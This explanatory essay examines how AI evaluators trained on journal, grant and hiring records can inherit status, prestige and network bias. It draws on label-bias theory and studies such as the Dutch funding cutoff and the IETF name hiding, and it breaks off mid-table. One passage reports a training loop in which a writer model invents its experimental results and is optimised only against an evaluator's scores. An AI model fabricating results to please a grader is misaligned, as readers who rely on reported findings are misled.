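# What AI Evaluators Learn from Biased Gatekeeping Records

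## Gatekeeping records as training data

A gatekeeping record stores an institution's past decisions to admit, fund, publish or rank people or work. Journals, funders, employers and universities all keep such records. AI researchers now use them to train evaluators, which are models that score, rank, accept or reject new work or the people behind it. Nobody has managed to write down what makes a research idea good, but the records contain many decisions by people whose job was to judge that. Those decisions also reflect famous names, institutional rank and personal connections, and it is an open question how much of this influence an evaluator learns along with the judgment.

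Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained evaluators on journal publication records in eight disciplines. One example is a pitch of about 150 words for a study of job applicants who list video gaming on a résumé. The study compares gaming with volleyball, at ordinary and high skill, to see how the hobby affects an applicant's chances. The pitch omits the authors, the journal and the results. The model must estimate the pitch's publication potential by answering with one word: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. The correct answer is the tier of the journal that published the article. After training on a few thousand examples, the models identified the tier of unfamiliar pitches at a rate well above chance, and in management they were right more often than a panel of journal editors.

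### What a record holds

The record behind that experiment consists only of an article, the journal it appeared in, and the tier that experts gave the journal. In management, the researchers sorted 19 journals into four tiers themselves. In the other seven fields, specialists nominated journals for each tier, and the researchers checked the nominations against citation figures and the journal lists that tenure committees use. Every article gets the tier of its journal, so a weak paper in an exceptional journal counts as exceptional.

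Conference records can be very detailed. For *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,991 papers from the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with over 16,000 reviewer comments. Each entry includes a senior reviewer's synthesis and, from each reviewer, a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions, and scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and the paper overall. Funders have records of panel scores and awards, employers have records of shortlists and hires, and universities have records of admissions.

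All of these records leave out a lot. A published article does not show whether other journals rejected it first. An employer can look up how its hires performed but not how the rejected applicants would have done. In this problem, called selective labels, later outcomes exist only, or mainly, for the cases the gatekeepers admitted. Personal ties are seldom recorded either. Editorial databases have no column for whether the editor once supervised the author.

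Researchers often remove names as well. *ProReviewer* (2026), for example, removed author names, affiliations and email addresses from the data for its reviewing agent. This changes the model's input but not the recorded decisions, which may still reflect who the author was, because editors commonly know who wrote a submission even when the referees do not.

### From record to evaluator

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of one task. The model takes in a pitch and assigns a probability to each of the four tier words. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded tier. If the article appeared in a "strong" journal and the model gave "strong" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39; at 0.8 it would be 0.22. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to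 lower the penalty, and repeats this for each pitch. Gong and colleagues trained models on 4,479 management pitches in this way, going through the set several times for some models. Only the tier word counts towards the penalty, so a model that gets the tier right by detecting a good question does as well in training as one that gets it right by detecting a fashionable topic.

The label can also be a number. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small model on 24,445 ICLR records from 2017 to 2024 to predict a paper's average review score from its abstract.

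Other evaluators learn from pairs of papers. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs from arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post work before review. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and period, because older papers have had longer to gather citations and some fields cite more than others. The model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. It is trained by reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers for each pair, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

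Citations reflect the judgment of readers rather than gatekeepers, and Gong and colleagues object to them for roughly that reason. Citations accumulate over years, depend on the venue and the author's network, and aren't available to reviewers when a paper is submitted. Journal tiers avoid the delay, but it is less clear that they avoid the influence of the author's network, since connections may have helped the paper get into the journal. Tong and colleagues ran comparisons that hold author, institution and topic roughly constant, but they concede that these cannot remove every bias from citation data.

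An evaluator can be used to train another model. Tong and colleagues gave a second model a paper and had it propose several follow-up ideas. The evaluator compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so an idea that beat three of its four rivals earned 0.75. Reinforcement learning then made the second model more likely to propose ideas like the winners. Weng and colleagues had an evaluator score three drafts of each machine-written paper, then trained the writer on the best and worst drafts as a pair. To save time, they had the writer make up its experimental results, so only the evaluator's scores separated good drafts from bad ones. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this arrangement as a closed loop.

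Yu and colleagues were more cautious, or at least had a problem that allowed caution. Their system searches for better algorithms and uses the evaluator only to discard ideas before any code runs. It discards those that score 5.5 or less, roughly the midpoint between rejection and acceptance at ICLR. Of 151 discarded ideas, 108 failed when executed and 43 succeeded. The filter saved a good deal of wasted computing but also threw out a fair number of workable ideas, and the team could count both because programs either run or crash. A pitch about gaming and résumés can't be checked this way, so any slant in the evaluator passes straight into what the second model is rewarded for producing.

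### Quality, labels and kinds of bias

Target quality is the property an evaluator is meant to judge, such as how much the field would learn if someone carried an idea out well. The evaluator's users should state this property in advance, and they usually cannot observe it directly. The label is the recorded outcome that the evaluator learns to predict, such as acceptance or journal tier. A label used in place of unrecorded quality is called a proxy label.

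Gong and colleagues say that their journal tiers are a proxy for the quality of ideas, and they list reasons the two can differ. A strong idea can end up in a minor journal because it was badly executed, and a modest idea can reach a top journal because the methods are excellent. Placement also depends on editorial discretion and the fit between manuscript and referee, and some journals sit on the border between two tiers. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore disagree with the record some of the time, so an evaluator that always agreed with it would misjudge some ideas.

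Part of the gap is label noise, meaning variation in decisions that is unrelated to who the author is. For example, one committee might accept an anonymous paper while another rejects the same paper because it happened to get an impatient referee.

Other parts depend on the author. Status bias is a difference in how evaluators judge the same work because of the author's reputation. For example, a referee gives a manuscript a 7 under a Nobel laureate's name but would have given it a 5 under a doctoral student's. Prestige bias is the same effect caused by the rank of the author's institution. A grant panel might favor a proposal from a famous university and pass over an identical one from a regional college. Network bias comes from personal or professional ties between evaluator and author, as when an editor accepts a former student's paper that she would have declined from a stranger.

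Each of these definitions includes the condition "when the work is the same" because famous laboratories may well do better work on average, with better equipment and more help. An evaluator that scores their papers higher is not biased for that reason alone. Likewise, a gap in acceptance rates between rich and poor universities is not enough to establish how much prestige bias there is, if any.

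The Matthew effect is the tendency of past recognition to bring further recognition beyond what the new work would earn. The sociologist Robert Merton named it in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Suppose that two equally good applicants fall just either side of a funding line. The winner lists the grant on the next application, the next panel counts it in the winner's favour, and ten years later the two careers look far apart. An evaluator that learns from the two CVs at that point is learning from a large difference that started mostly as noise.

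A field's tastes can also bias its records, separately from any bias about status. Reviewers may prefer incremental work to novel work, or favour whatever approach currently dominates, and Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit both preferences. A panel that rejects every risky proposal, regardless of who submits it, has no status bias. An identity swap is a test that changes only the stated author or institution and compares the evaluator's scores. It would reveal no problem in a model trained on that panel's decisions, though the model might be a poor guide to which ideas deserve funding.

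Taste and status sometimes overlap. If a few well-known departments set the fashion, a fashionable topic is a status cue (anything in the input that reveals or correlates with the author's standing). Style can be one too. An evaluator could therefore favour well-known authors without receiving their names.

### Why records, and why now

Papers are now submitted faster than people can read them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and names AI tools as one cause. On October 1, arXiv tightened its limit on submissions per person, but it still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Conferences are in a similar position. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking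 It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. AAAI also had an AI system write one review for each of the 22,977 papers that passed the initial checks, which took less than a day.

General-purpose models can write a review on request, but it is harder to make them selective. Verma asked six OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5, to review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. GPT-5.5, which Gong and colleagues tested in May 2026, was still only slightly better than chance at naming journal tiers.

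Records supply the missing strictness, and they are very cheap. For their human comparison in management, Gong and colleagues individually recruited 48 editors and editorial board members and collected 384 ratings. The publication record gave them 4,479 labelled pitches in the same field, and fine-tuning the smallest commercial model on a field's labels cost about $10. They propose using such evaluators for triage, where confident predictions would send papers to fast acceptance or rejection and human reviewers would handle the rest. They think the approach may extend to grants, venture capital, hiring and promotion.

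### A pooled standard or an inherited hierarchy

Gong and colleagues argue that gatekeeping records pool many noisy judgments into a usable standard. Individual reviewers agree little. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, journal reviewers scored 0.17 in a meta-analysis of 48 studies that they cite, and their own panel of editors scored 0.047. The editors agreed more when only the rough order of the pitches counted, which suggests that they shared a sense of which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. Averaging reduces random errors, and the average of a hundred independent judgments has a tenth of the random error of one. An evaluator trained on these records does something similar across papers. Each paper has only one label, but thousands of papers resemble one another in some respect, so the random errors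 in their labels tend to cancel and whatever the gatekeepers had in common remains.

The rival answer is that gatekeepers can also share biases. If most editors add half a point for a ranked department, averaging the scores of a thousand editors doesn't remove the bias, and a longer record only lets a model estimate it more precisely. Journal tiers could also be very stable even if a good part of the ranking were inherited. Strong departments send their best work to the top journals because tenure committees count those journals, and the people who get tenure that way later fill the editorial boards.

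Defenders of pooling can reply that their pitches are short, machine-written summaries without names, so they reveal little about an author's standing. Gong and colleagues add that models without fine-tuning stay near chance, although their pretraining data probably included plenty about journal rankings, so surface cues alone cannot be enough. The reply has some force against the crudest version of the worry but is weaker against the subtler one, because fine-tuning on tiers gives a model its first chance to learn which topics and phrasings go with which tier.

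An evaluator that has learned the hierarchy will match a hierarchical record just as well as one that has learned the standard, so accuracy on past decisions can't distinguish them. One way to tell them apart is to change the name on the work while keeping the work the same. Another is to compare their judgments with a measure of quality other than the gatekeeping decision, such as whether another team can replicate the finding.

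## Theory: what can be learned from biased decisions

In its simplest form, a gatekeeper's decision depends on the quality of the work, the standing of the author and chance. Suppose an editor gives each paper a score,

score = Q + bS + e,

and accepts it if the score clears a bar. Q is the quality of the work. S is 1 for a high-status author and 0 for anyone else, so b is the status bias, the number of points that a famous name adds to the same work. The last term, e, is label noise. Prestige bias and network bias would enter as further terms like bS.

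The record stores none of these quantities. It holds the text, perhaps the author's name, and whether the paper was accepted. Suppose a hundred papers look the same in a model's input, and the editor accepted 60 of them. If the model gives each paper a probability p of acceptance, its average penalty in training is −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This is 0.78 at p = 0.8, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards 60%, whether the editor accepted all 60 papers on merit or ten of them for the name. More data brings the prediction closer to 60%, but it is still the chance of acceptance given the input, and quality affects it only as far as quality affected the editor's decisions.

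The same holds for evaluators that predict review scores. Under the usual squared-error penalty, the best prediction is the average score reviewers gave such papers, including any points they gave for the name.

### A pool of four groups

For example, a pool of submissions might have four groups of equal size, with a panel that accepts submissions from these groups at different rates.

| Group | Share the panel accepts |
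|---|---|
| Good work, high-status author | 80% |
| Good work, low-status author | 60% |
| Weak work, high-status author | 40% |
| Weak work, low-status author | 20% |

Good work has a 40-point advantage, and high status has a 20-point advantage. The panel accepts half the pool. Of the papers it accepts, 70% are good and 60% have high-status authors.

A model trained on a long record of these decisions, with both quality and status in its input, learns to predict the four acceptance rates in the table. If it ranks papers by predicted acceptance and accepts the top half, it takes the top two groups, which contain all the good papers and no weak ones. Low-status authors get half the places, matching their share of the pool. The model does better than the panel on both quality and fairness, although nobody corrected the data. The panel's decisions varied within each group, so some good papers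 lost out to weak ones, whereas the ranking treats every paper in a group alike.

That consistency is harmful when places are scarce. If the model fills only a quarter of the pool, it takes only good work by high-status authors. Good work by low-status authors, which the panel accepted 60% of the time, is never accepted. If the panel had halved its acceptances at random, 40% of the places would still have gone to low-status authors. Checking the quality of the accepted work would not reveal the problem, because all of it is good.

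Even the favorable result at half the pool depends on the panel having given quality more weight than status. If the two middle rates are swapped, the panel accepts 40% of good low-status work and 60% of weak high-status work, and its acceptances are 60% good and 70% high-status. A model that fills half the pool then accepts only high-status authors, and half of the work it accepts is weak, so it does worse than the panel on both quality and status bias.

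Hiding the authors' names helps less than one might hope, because the text can still indicate status. Suppose the original rates apply and the model sees quality but not status. The text also carries a stylistic marker, perhaps a way of phrasing contributions, that appears in 90% of high-status work and 10% of low-status work. Among good papers with the marker, 90% come from high-status authors, so their acceptance rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60, or 78%. The rate is 62% for good papers without the marker, 38% for weak papers with it, and 22% for weak papers without it. The top quarter of the model's ranking therefore consists of good papers with the marker, and 90% of them have high-status authors. An identity swap on this model would find no effect, because the name isn't in its input.

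Adding the marker to a paper raises its predicted acceptance by 16 points, which is the panel's 20-point status gap multiplied by 0.8, the difference between 90% and 10%. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Islev, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. A trained model's bias has two parts. The first is the bias it would have had with fair labels. The second is the gap that biased labelling opened between two groups, multiplied by how far the input reveals a person's group.

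The researchers checked the rule on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored these from 4 to 20, with most applicants between 10 and 17. The researchers treated the scores as the truth, then added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted the same from women's. They trained models on lists of numbers that summarise each application's text. Changing the signs of gender in an application moved the estimated probability that it came from a man by 91 percentage points. At b = 2.5, the rule predicts that a model will score the male version of an application almost four points higher, and the measured biases matched the rule almost perfectly. When the top 20% by predicted score were admitted, the share of women fell to about zero. This repeats, in real applications, the result from the four-group pool when places were scarce, although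 a planted gap of five points is very large on the officers' scale.

The rule assumes that the bias in the labels depends on group membership alone. This may not hold for status. A famous name probably helps a borderline paper a great deal but a hopeless or brilliant one only a little, so there would be no single gap for the rule to multiply.

### One table, several explanations

The example has so far treated the 20-point gap as bias, but the records alone can't show whether it is. "Good" and "weak" describe only what the record captures about the work. Suppose that some papers also have a strength that the panel can see but the record omits, such as unusually careful data collection, and that the panel ignores names. It accepts 90% of good papers with this strength and 50% of those without it. For weak papers, the rates are 50% and 10%. If three-quarters of high-status papers and one-quarter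 of low-status papers have the strength, regardless of whether they are good or weak, the panel accepts 80% of good high-status papers, 60% of good low-status papers, 40% of weak high-status papers and 20% of weak low-status papers. These are the same rates as in the earlier table, but here they arise without status bias.

A mixture of bias and hidden strength could also produce the table. A 10-point bonus for famous names would produce it if the hidden strength were more evenly spread, with a gap of 25 points between the groups instead of 50. If the gap were 75 points, a panel that marked famous authors down by 10 points could produce it too. A million more decisions would make the estimates of the four rates very precise but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations. Statisticians call this an identification problem. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes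 the same problem for engineers who build a hiring model, since many combinations of candidate quality, bias and noise could have generated their data.

Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which a decision-maker prefers one group, from statistical discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses group membership to guess at something unseen. In the hidden-strength story the panel does neither, but the model discriminates statistically. The model has no data on how carefully the authors collected their data, so it uses status as a stand-in, and changing the name on a good paper moves its prediction by 20 points. This is a status bias that the panel did not have, and it makes the prediction too low for a low-status author who did collect the data carefully.

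Islev and colleagues found something of this kind in their admissions data. Before they planted any bias, their model scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower on average than the female version. The gap almost vanished when they gave the model more information, including details of academic performance that the text summaries had captured poorly. They attribute the gap to the model using gender as a proxy for the missing details. They suggest that missing information may also explain why Amazon's internal hiring tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". A model that lacked some job-relevant feature correlated with gender could have behaved in much the same way, though the tool's behaviour is usually attributed to bias in the company's past hiring.

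Auditing a model is therefore easier than auditing the record behind it. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, explains that a model's auditor can know everything that goes into it, so no unseen attribute can explain a difference in its output. An auditor of human decisions cannot rule out that people responded to something nobody wrote down. An identity swap can thus show that an evaluator uses status, but not whether the original editors were biased.

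Richer records help somewhat in detecting discrimination. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) considers doctoral applicants whose files go to several graduate schools, each of which accepts or rejects them. Some patterns in these decisions would be evidence of one kind of discrimination or the other. But taste-based discrimination can also be present without affecting the pattern, so the absence of such evidence does not show that the schools treat applicants fairly. A survey, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), describes a test by Martin and Marx that can detect differences in treatment that no difference in information could explain. The test requires that the candidate's true quality become known whether they are accepted or rejected, but journals and funders rarely learn how good the rejected work was.

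The choice between these explanations affects how people should build an evaluator. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) examines when withholding information makes a model more accurate. Extra information generally helps if the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, but it can do harm if the label is systematically biased. The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. That person has probably committed *fewer* offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. Including the district therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests and can make it worse at predicting crime.

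A CV may work the same way. If past panels favoured ranked universities, a researcher from an unranked one had to do better work to get the same list of publications. Among researchers with the same publications, a ranked university would then predict more future acceptances but weaker future work, and designers should leave the university's rank out. But if ranked universities improve their researchers' next papers, leaving it out could discard useful information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' condition for dropping a feature is that, with the other inputs held fixed, its correlations with the label and with the truth have opposite signs. Anyone with the record can compute the correlation with the label, but estimating the correlation with the truth usually requires assumptions that nobody can check.

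### Noise as an accidental experiment

Pooling many decisions cancels random errors but not shared ones. *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (2024) reports an algorithm that learned from error-prone human labels and became more accurate than those labels. Experiments on weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a weaker one's labels, aim for a similar result. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022), by contrast, describes a case in which most experts judge one group correctly but the other no better than chance, and a model trained on the combined labels can learn their bias.

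Cowgill argues, most fully in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), that noise in human decisions can help a model correct a bias shared by everyone whose decisions it learns from. Suppose a recruiter has one interview slot and two candidates. The candidate from an elite college would pass the interview with probability 30%, and the candidate from an ordinary college would pass with probability 60%. The recruiter likes elite colleges enough to favour the weaker candidate, but is inconsistent, for reasons such as the weather or last night's match, and picks the ordinary-college candidate with probability q, between zero and a half.

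The company's data shows only whether each candidate both got an interview and passed it, not whom the recruiter chose to interview. The rate is q × 60% for ordinary-college candidates and (1 − q) × 30% for elite-college candidates. A model trained on this label always picks the type with the higher rate.

If q is 40%, the rates are 24% and 18%. The model picks the ordinary-college candidate every time, and 60% of its choices pass, compared with 42% of the recruiter's. The recruiter's occasional lapses worked like a randomised trial of candidates the recruiter would normally have passed over. If q is 20%, the rates are 12% and 24%. The model now picks the elite candidate every time, and its pass rate is 30%, below the recruiter's 36%, because it never picks the ordinary-college candidate, whom the recruiter sometimes picked by lapse. With no noise, the model copies the recruiter exactly.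 Cowgill's general condition for improvement is q > p0/(p0 + p1), where p1 is the better candidate's chance of passing and p0 is the weaker one's. Here the threshold is one-third.

The correction is complete only if the recruiter picks at random. At q = 40%, the ratio of predicted rates is 4 to 3, while the true ratio is 2 to 1, so the model still undervalues ordinary-college candidates. They could lose again once a third kind of applicant competes.

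Cowgill adds that a little noise is enough to correct a large bias. This is true if "large" refers to the difference in quality, since with pass rates of 90% and 10% the threshold falls to 10%. It isn't true if "large" refers to the strength of the recruiter's preference, because for given pass rates, a recruiter who likes elite colleges more needs more noise to reach the same q.

Testing evaluators against the record can favor those that reproduce its bias. The successful model, at q = 40%, matches the recruiter's choices 40% of the time, while the model that copies a perfectly consistent, biased recruiter matches that recruiter's choices 100% of the time. Cowgill warns that engineers who avoid projects with poor fit to historical data will avoid the settings in which their models could reduce bias the most.

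Cowgill has since reported encouraging results from a field experiment in hiring, but the argument may not fully carry over to journals and funders. Their decisions are noisy, judging by how little reviewers agree, but the argument also needs a label that includes a fair second test. If the record held only the recruiter's choice of whom to interview, the rates at q = 40% would be 40% for the ordinary-college candidate and 60% for the elite one, and the model would rank the elite candidate higher, as the recruiter did. More noise would not change that ranking unless the recruiter's choices became a coin toss. The model in the four-group pool improved on its panel without a second test, but that panel already accepted good work more often than weak work at each level of status. An acceptance or a journal tier is usually closer to the recruiter's choice than to the interview result. A journal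 comes nearer to Cowgill's model if the editor screens submissions by name and anonymous referees then decide.

The second test must also be reasonably fair. Cowgill considers evaluators who undervalue the better type's successes by a fraction δ. Even with the most helpful amount of noise, the model picks the better type only if δ is below 1 − p0/p1, which is one-half in the recruiting example. (One of the paper's proofs has a plus sign in place of the minus, which would put this limit above 1, but another proposition has the correct sign.) Above the limit, the model entrenches the bias no matter how erratic the recruiter was.

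The noise must also be random, unrelated to the candidate's quality or to anything else the record omits. This assumption seems the most likely to fail for gatekeepers. An editor may accept a paper by an unknown author after hearing the author give an excellent talk. In the data, that acceptance looks like random noise, but because the talk influenced it, the paper's later success is a poor guide to how other unknown authors would have done. Cowgill also concedes that some preferences may be too consistent to leave enough variation to learn from. Recruiters might waver over grades and college majors but not over race or gender.

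Employers can deliberately learn about groups they have seldom hired, rather than wait for accidents to provide the data. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, point out that standard hiring algorithms only select the kinds of candidates that past data already favour. They built an algorithm that gives extra credit to candidates whose prospects are uncertain and who could therefore turn out better than predicted.

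### When selection reverses the bias

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) assume that decision-makers, like the editor who heard the talk, act partly on information that never reaches the data. As a result, a model trained on biased decisions can, oddly, favour the group that the decision-makers disfavoured.

Suppose a funder receives many applications that look identical on paper. An interview reveals each project's true chance of success, which is spread evenly between 0 and 100% for high-status and low-status applicants alike. Nobody records the interviews. The funder supports high-status applicants whose chance is above 50% but, out of bias, requires 70% from low-status applicants. The funded high-status projects succeed 75% of the time and the funded low-status ones 85%. A model trained on the outcomes of funded projects will rate low-status applicants higher. If the funder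 had applied the same bar to everyone, the model would have rated both groups equally.

The result depends on the label, and the same funder can produce the opposite one.

| What the model predicts | Cases in training | High-status | Low-status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Funded projects only | 75% | 85% |
| Funding | All applications | 50% | 30% |
| Funding followed by success | All applications | 37.5% | 25.5% |

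Rambachan and Roth proved that this pattern is general under their assumptions. As bias against a group increases, predictions of the outcome among selected cases become more favourable to that group or stay the same, which they call bias reversal. Predictions of the decision itself inherit the bias and become less favourable to the group. So do predictions of the combined label, which counts everyone the decision-maker turned down as a failure. The results differ because a higher bar changes *which* low-status projects appear in the first row, while in the other rows it changes the labels themselves.

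Reversal does not make the model accurate. The true average chance of success is 50% in both groups, so 75% and 85% are both too high, and the second is further off. Rambachan and Roth distinguish a prediction's accuracy from whom it favours.

Their running example is police searches, in which bias means searching Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. They illustrated it with New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They removed some of the actual searches from the data to imitate police forces with different degrees of bias. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models, to stand in for the unrecorded information. As the simulated bias increased, the model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the models trained on the decision to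 search, or on the combined label, placed more of them there. The people and searches are real, but the researchers set the bias themselves, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often reversal happens in practice.

The result can still hold when decision-makers are noisy, if the noise is independent of the outcome and the unrecorded information and meets a technical condition on its distribution. Hiding group membership from the model doesn't change the result if the rest of the input reveals the group perfectly. If the input reveals it only partly, the gap between groups can move in either direction, depending on whom the marginal cases resemble. Style and topic probably reveal an author's status only partly, so the theory gives no firm prediction for evaluators that read anonymised text.

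Reversal requires the decision-maker to know something relevant that the record omits. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) states that if selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded input, then outcomes among the selected cases are a fair guide to all of those cases. A funder that chose by lottery among identical files would meet this condition. Hospitals often do not, because doctors order tests partly on the basis of clinical signs missing from the model's input, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes for heart patients.

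The theorem also assumes that people measure the outcome without bias, which is doubtful in research. If the funder counts citations, and a famous name attracts citations to mediocre work, the Matthew effect works against the reversal. In the example, a reputation that added more than 10 points to the measured success of high-status projects would cancel the reversal. The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of discrimination. Rambachan and Roth model a decision-maker with a plain taste against one group, and they note that stereotypes, or noisier judgments about one group than another, might lead to other conclusions. Noisier judgments seem quite likely for unknown authors, since editors have less information about them.

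Cowgill's recruiting data uses the same combined label as Rambachan and Roth, selected and then successful, but Cowgill reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The two results are compatible because Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on more and less biased decisions, while Cowgill compares a model with the people whose decisions it was trained on. In the recruiting example, a stronger taste for elite colleges lowers q and therefore the model's prediction for ordinary-college candidates, so the model inherits the bias as Rambachan and Roth describe. It still makes better choices than the recruiter as long as q stays above one-third.

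Most of the evaluators built on gatekeeping records so far predict decisions or review scores, so they are closest to the funding row of the table. If editors held unknown authors to a higher bar, papers by unknown authors in a top journal should be better on average than those by famous authors. A model cannot learn this difference from journal-tier labels, because every paper in a journal gets the same label.

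## Observational studies of status and connections in gatekeeping

Researchers can't separate status bias from unrecorded quality using past decisions alone. To measure the bias in real institutions, they look for cases where an author's status changed while the work stayed the same, or where authors gained status largely by chance.

### Merton's laureates

Robert Merton based his 1968 essay, *The Matthew Effect in Science*, largely on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. Laureates described getting too much credit for papers written with younger colleagues, because readers remembered the name they already knew. Merton also described a slower process, explained in *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012), in which a famous scientist attracts money, good students and a post at a well-equipped university, which can improve the scientist's later work. An evaluator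 that favours the later work may be right to do so.

Two of Merton's stories anticipate later research designs. In one, somebody left Lord Rayleigh's name off a manuscript. A committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning that the author was one of Britain's leading physicists. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) quotes this story at length. The other is about the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. Merton wrote of a "41st chair" for people who never got in but were as talented as the members. Election raises a person's status sharply, even when the candidate who just missed out was equally good.

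Neither the interviews nor the stories show how common any of this is. Laureates are mostly very good scientists, so even a perfectly fair system would give their work a lot of recognition.

### Either side of a funding line

The Dutch research council, NWO, runs a grant competition for researchers who have recently finished their doctorates. Its committees score the applicants and award €250,000 to each one above a cutoff. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the applicants ranked one or two places above the cutoff with those ranked one or two places below it. A slightly more generous referee could have reversed the outcome for these applicants, so the comparison approximates a lottery as long as the two groups are otherwise alike.

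| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 excluding the original award. Applicants at other neighbouring ranks showed no similar gap. If ability alone explained the difference, later funding should have risen gradually with rank instead of jumping at the funding cutoff.

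Later panels do not seem to have been rewarding better output either. Publications and citations rose with rank but did not jump at the funding cutoff, before or after the award. Bol and colleagues consider this consistent with panels giving credit for the earlier grant itself, though they acknowledge that the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

Part of the gap arose because narrow losers applied less often for mid-career grants. Among those who did apply, 25% of the narrow losers won a grant, compared with 44% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same 25% success rate, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won a grant instead of 10%. By this estimate, the difference in application rates explains 5 of the 16 points between the groups, and the winners' greater success with later panels explains the other 11. This division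 is rough, because losers who try again may be stronger candidates than those who give up, or only more persistent.

If a model learned from the mid-career decisions to favour early winners, it would be rewarding something close to luck among applicants who had been near the early cutoff. The record also omits the early losers who never applied again, and adjusting its labels could not add them.

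The Dutch effect may be unusually large. At funders in Canada and elsewhere in Europe, the gap near the funding cutoff appears to be only a few points, and it seems to come mainly from differences in who applies again rather than from higher review scores.

### A prize for the author of an old paper

A grant or prize can change a scientist's later work but not papers already in print. Azoulay and colleagues used this fact to study appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives American life scientists large budgets and considerable prestige. For 424 scientists appointed between 1984 and 2003, they tried to pair each paper published before the appointment with one by an early-career prize winner who had not been appointed. The two papers in a pair had appeared in the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had gathered citations at nearly the same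 rate until the appointment. About half of the papers had a close match, which left 3,636 pairs.

If appointment makes readers think better of a scientist's existing work, the scientist's paper should then receive more citations than its twin. Overall, the scientists' papers received only slightly more citations in the first year after appointment, and the difference then faded. Papers published two or more years before the appointment gained almost nothing, but those from the year just before it received 24 more citations over the following decade than their twins, which averaged 68. An increase of that size would lift a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

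The researchers also followed the approach of earlier studies, matching scientists by their past record and comparing their later papers. The appointed scientists' papers received about 10 more citations each, but this difference shrank by more than a third when both papers in a pair had to come from the same journal. Much of what looks like a reward for status may therefore be a reward for better papers, and audits of gatekeeping records that compare only groups of people could overstate the bias in the same way.

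The gain for recent papers was roughly twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it was concentrated among papers that covered novel topics or drew on distant fields. Readers seem to rely on the author's name when they find the work hard to judge. This is worrying for gatekeeping because editors and panels judge even newer work, which has no citations. But the estimate is least reliable for recent papers, because a paper published a few months before the appointment has very little citation history to match on.

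The result applies most directly to evaluators trained to predict citations, such as the one Tong and colleagues trained on pairs of papers. When the two papers in a pair are otherwise close, the one by a famous author could get more citations because of the author's reputation.

### Names hidden by a busy office

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is where engineers agree on the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a proposal, and staff announce it by email with its title, authors and abstract. Between 2000 and 2003, when submissions overwhelmed the clerks, usually just before a meeting, they often replaced some of the names with "et al." Simcoe and Waguespack realised that this had repeated Lord Rayleigh's accident many times. They counted an author as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job similar to editing a journal.

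Their simplest estimates, for 3,719 proposals from individuals, imply these rates of eventual publication:

| | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A chair among the authors | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| No chair among the authors | 5.5% | 0.5% |

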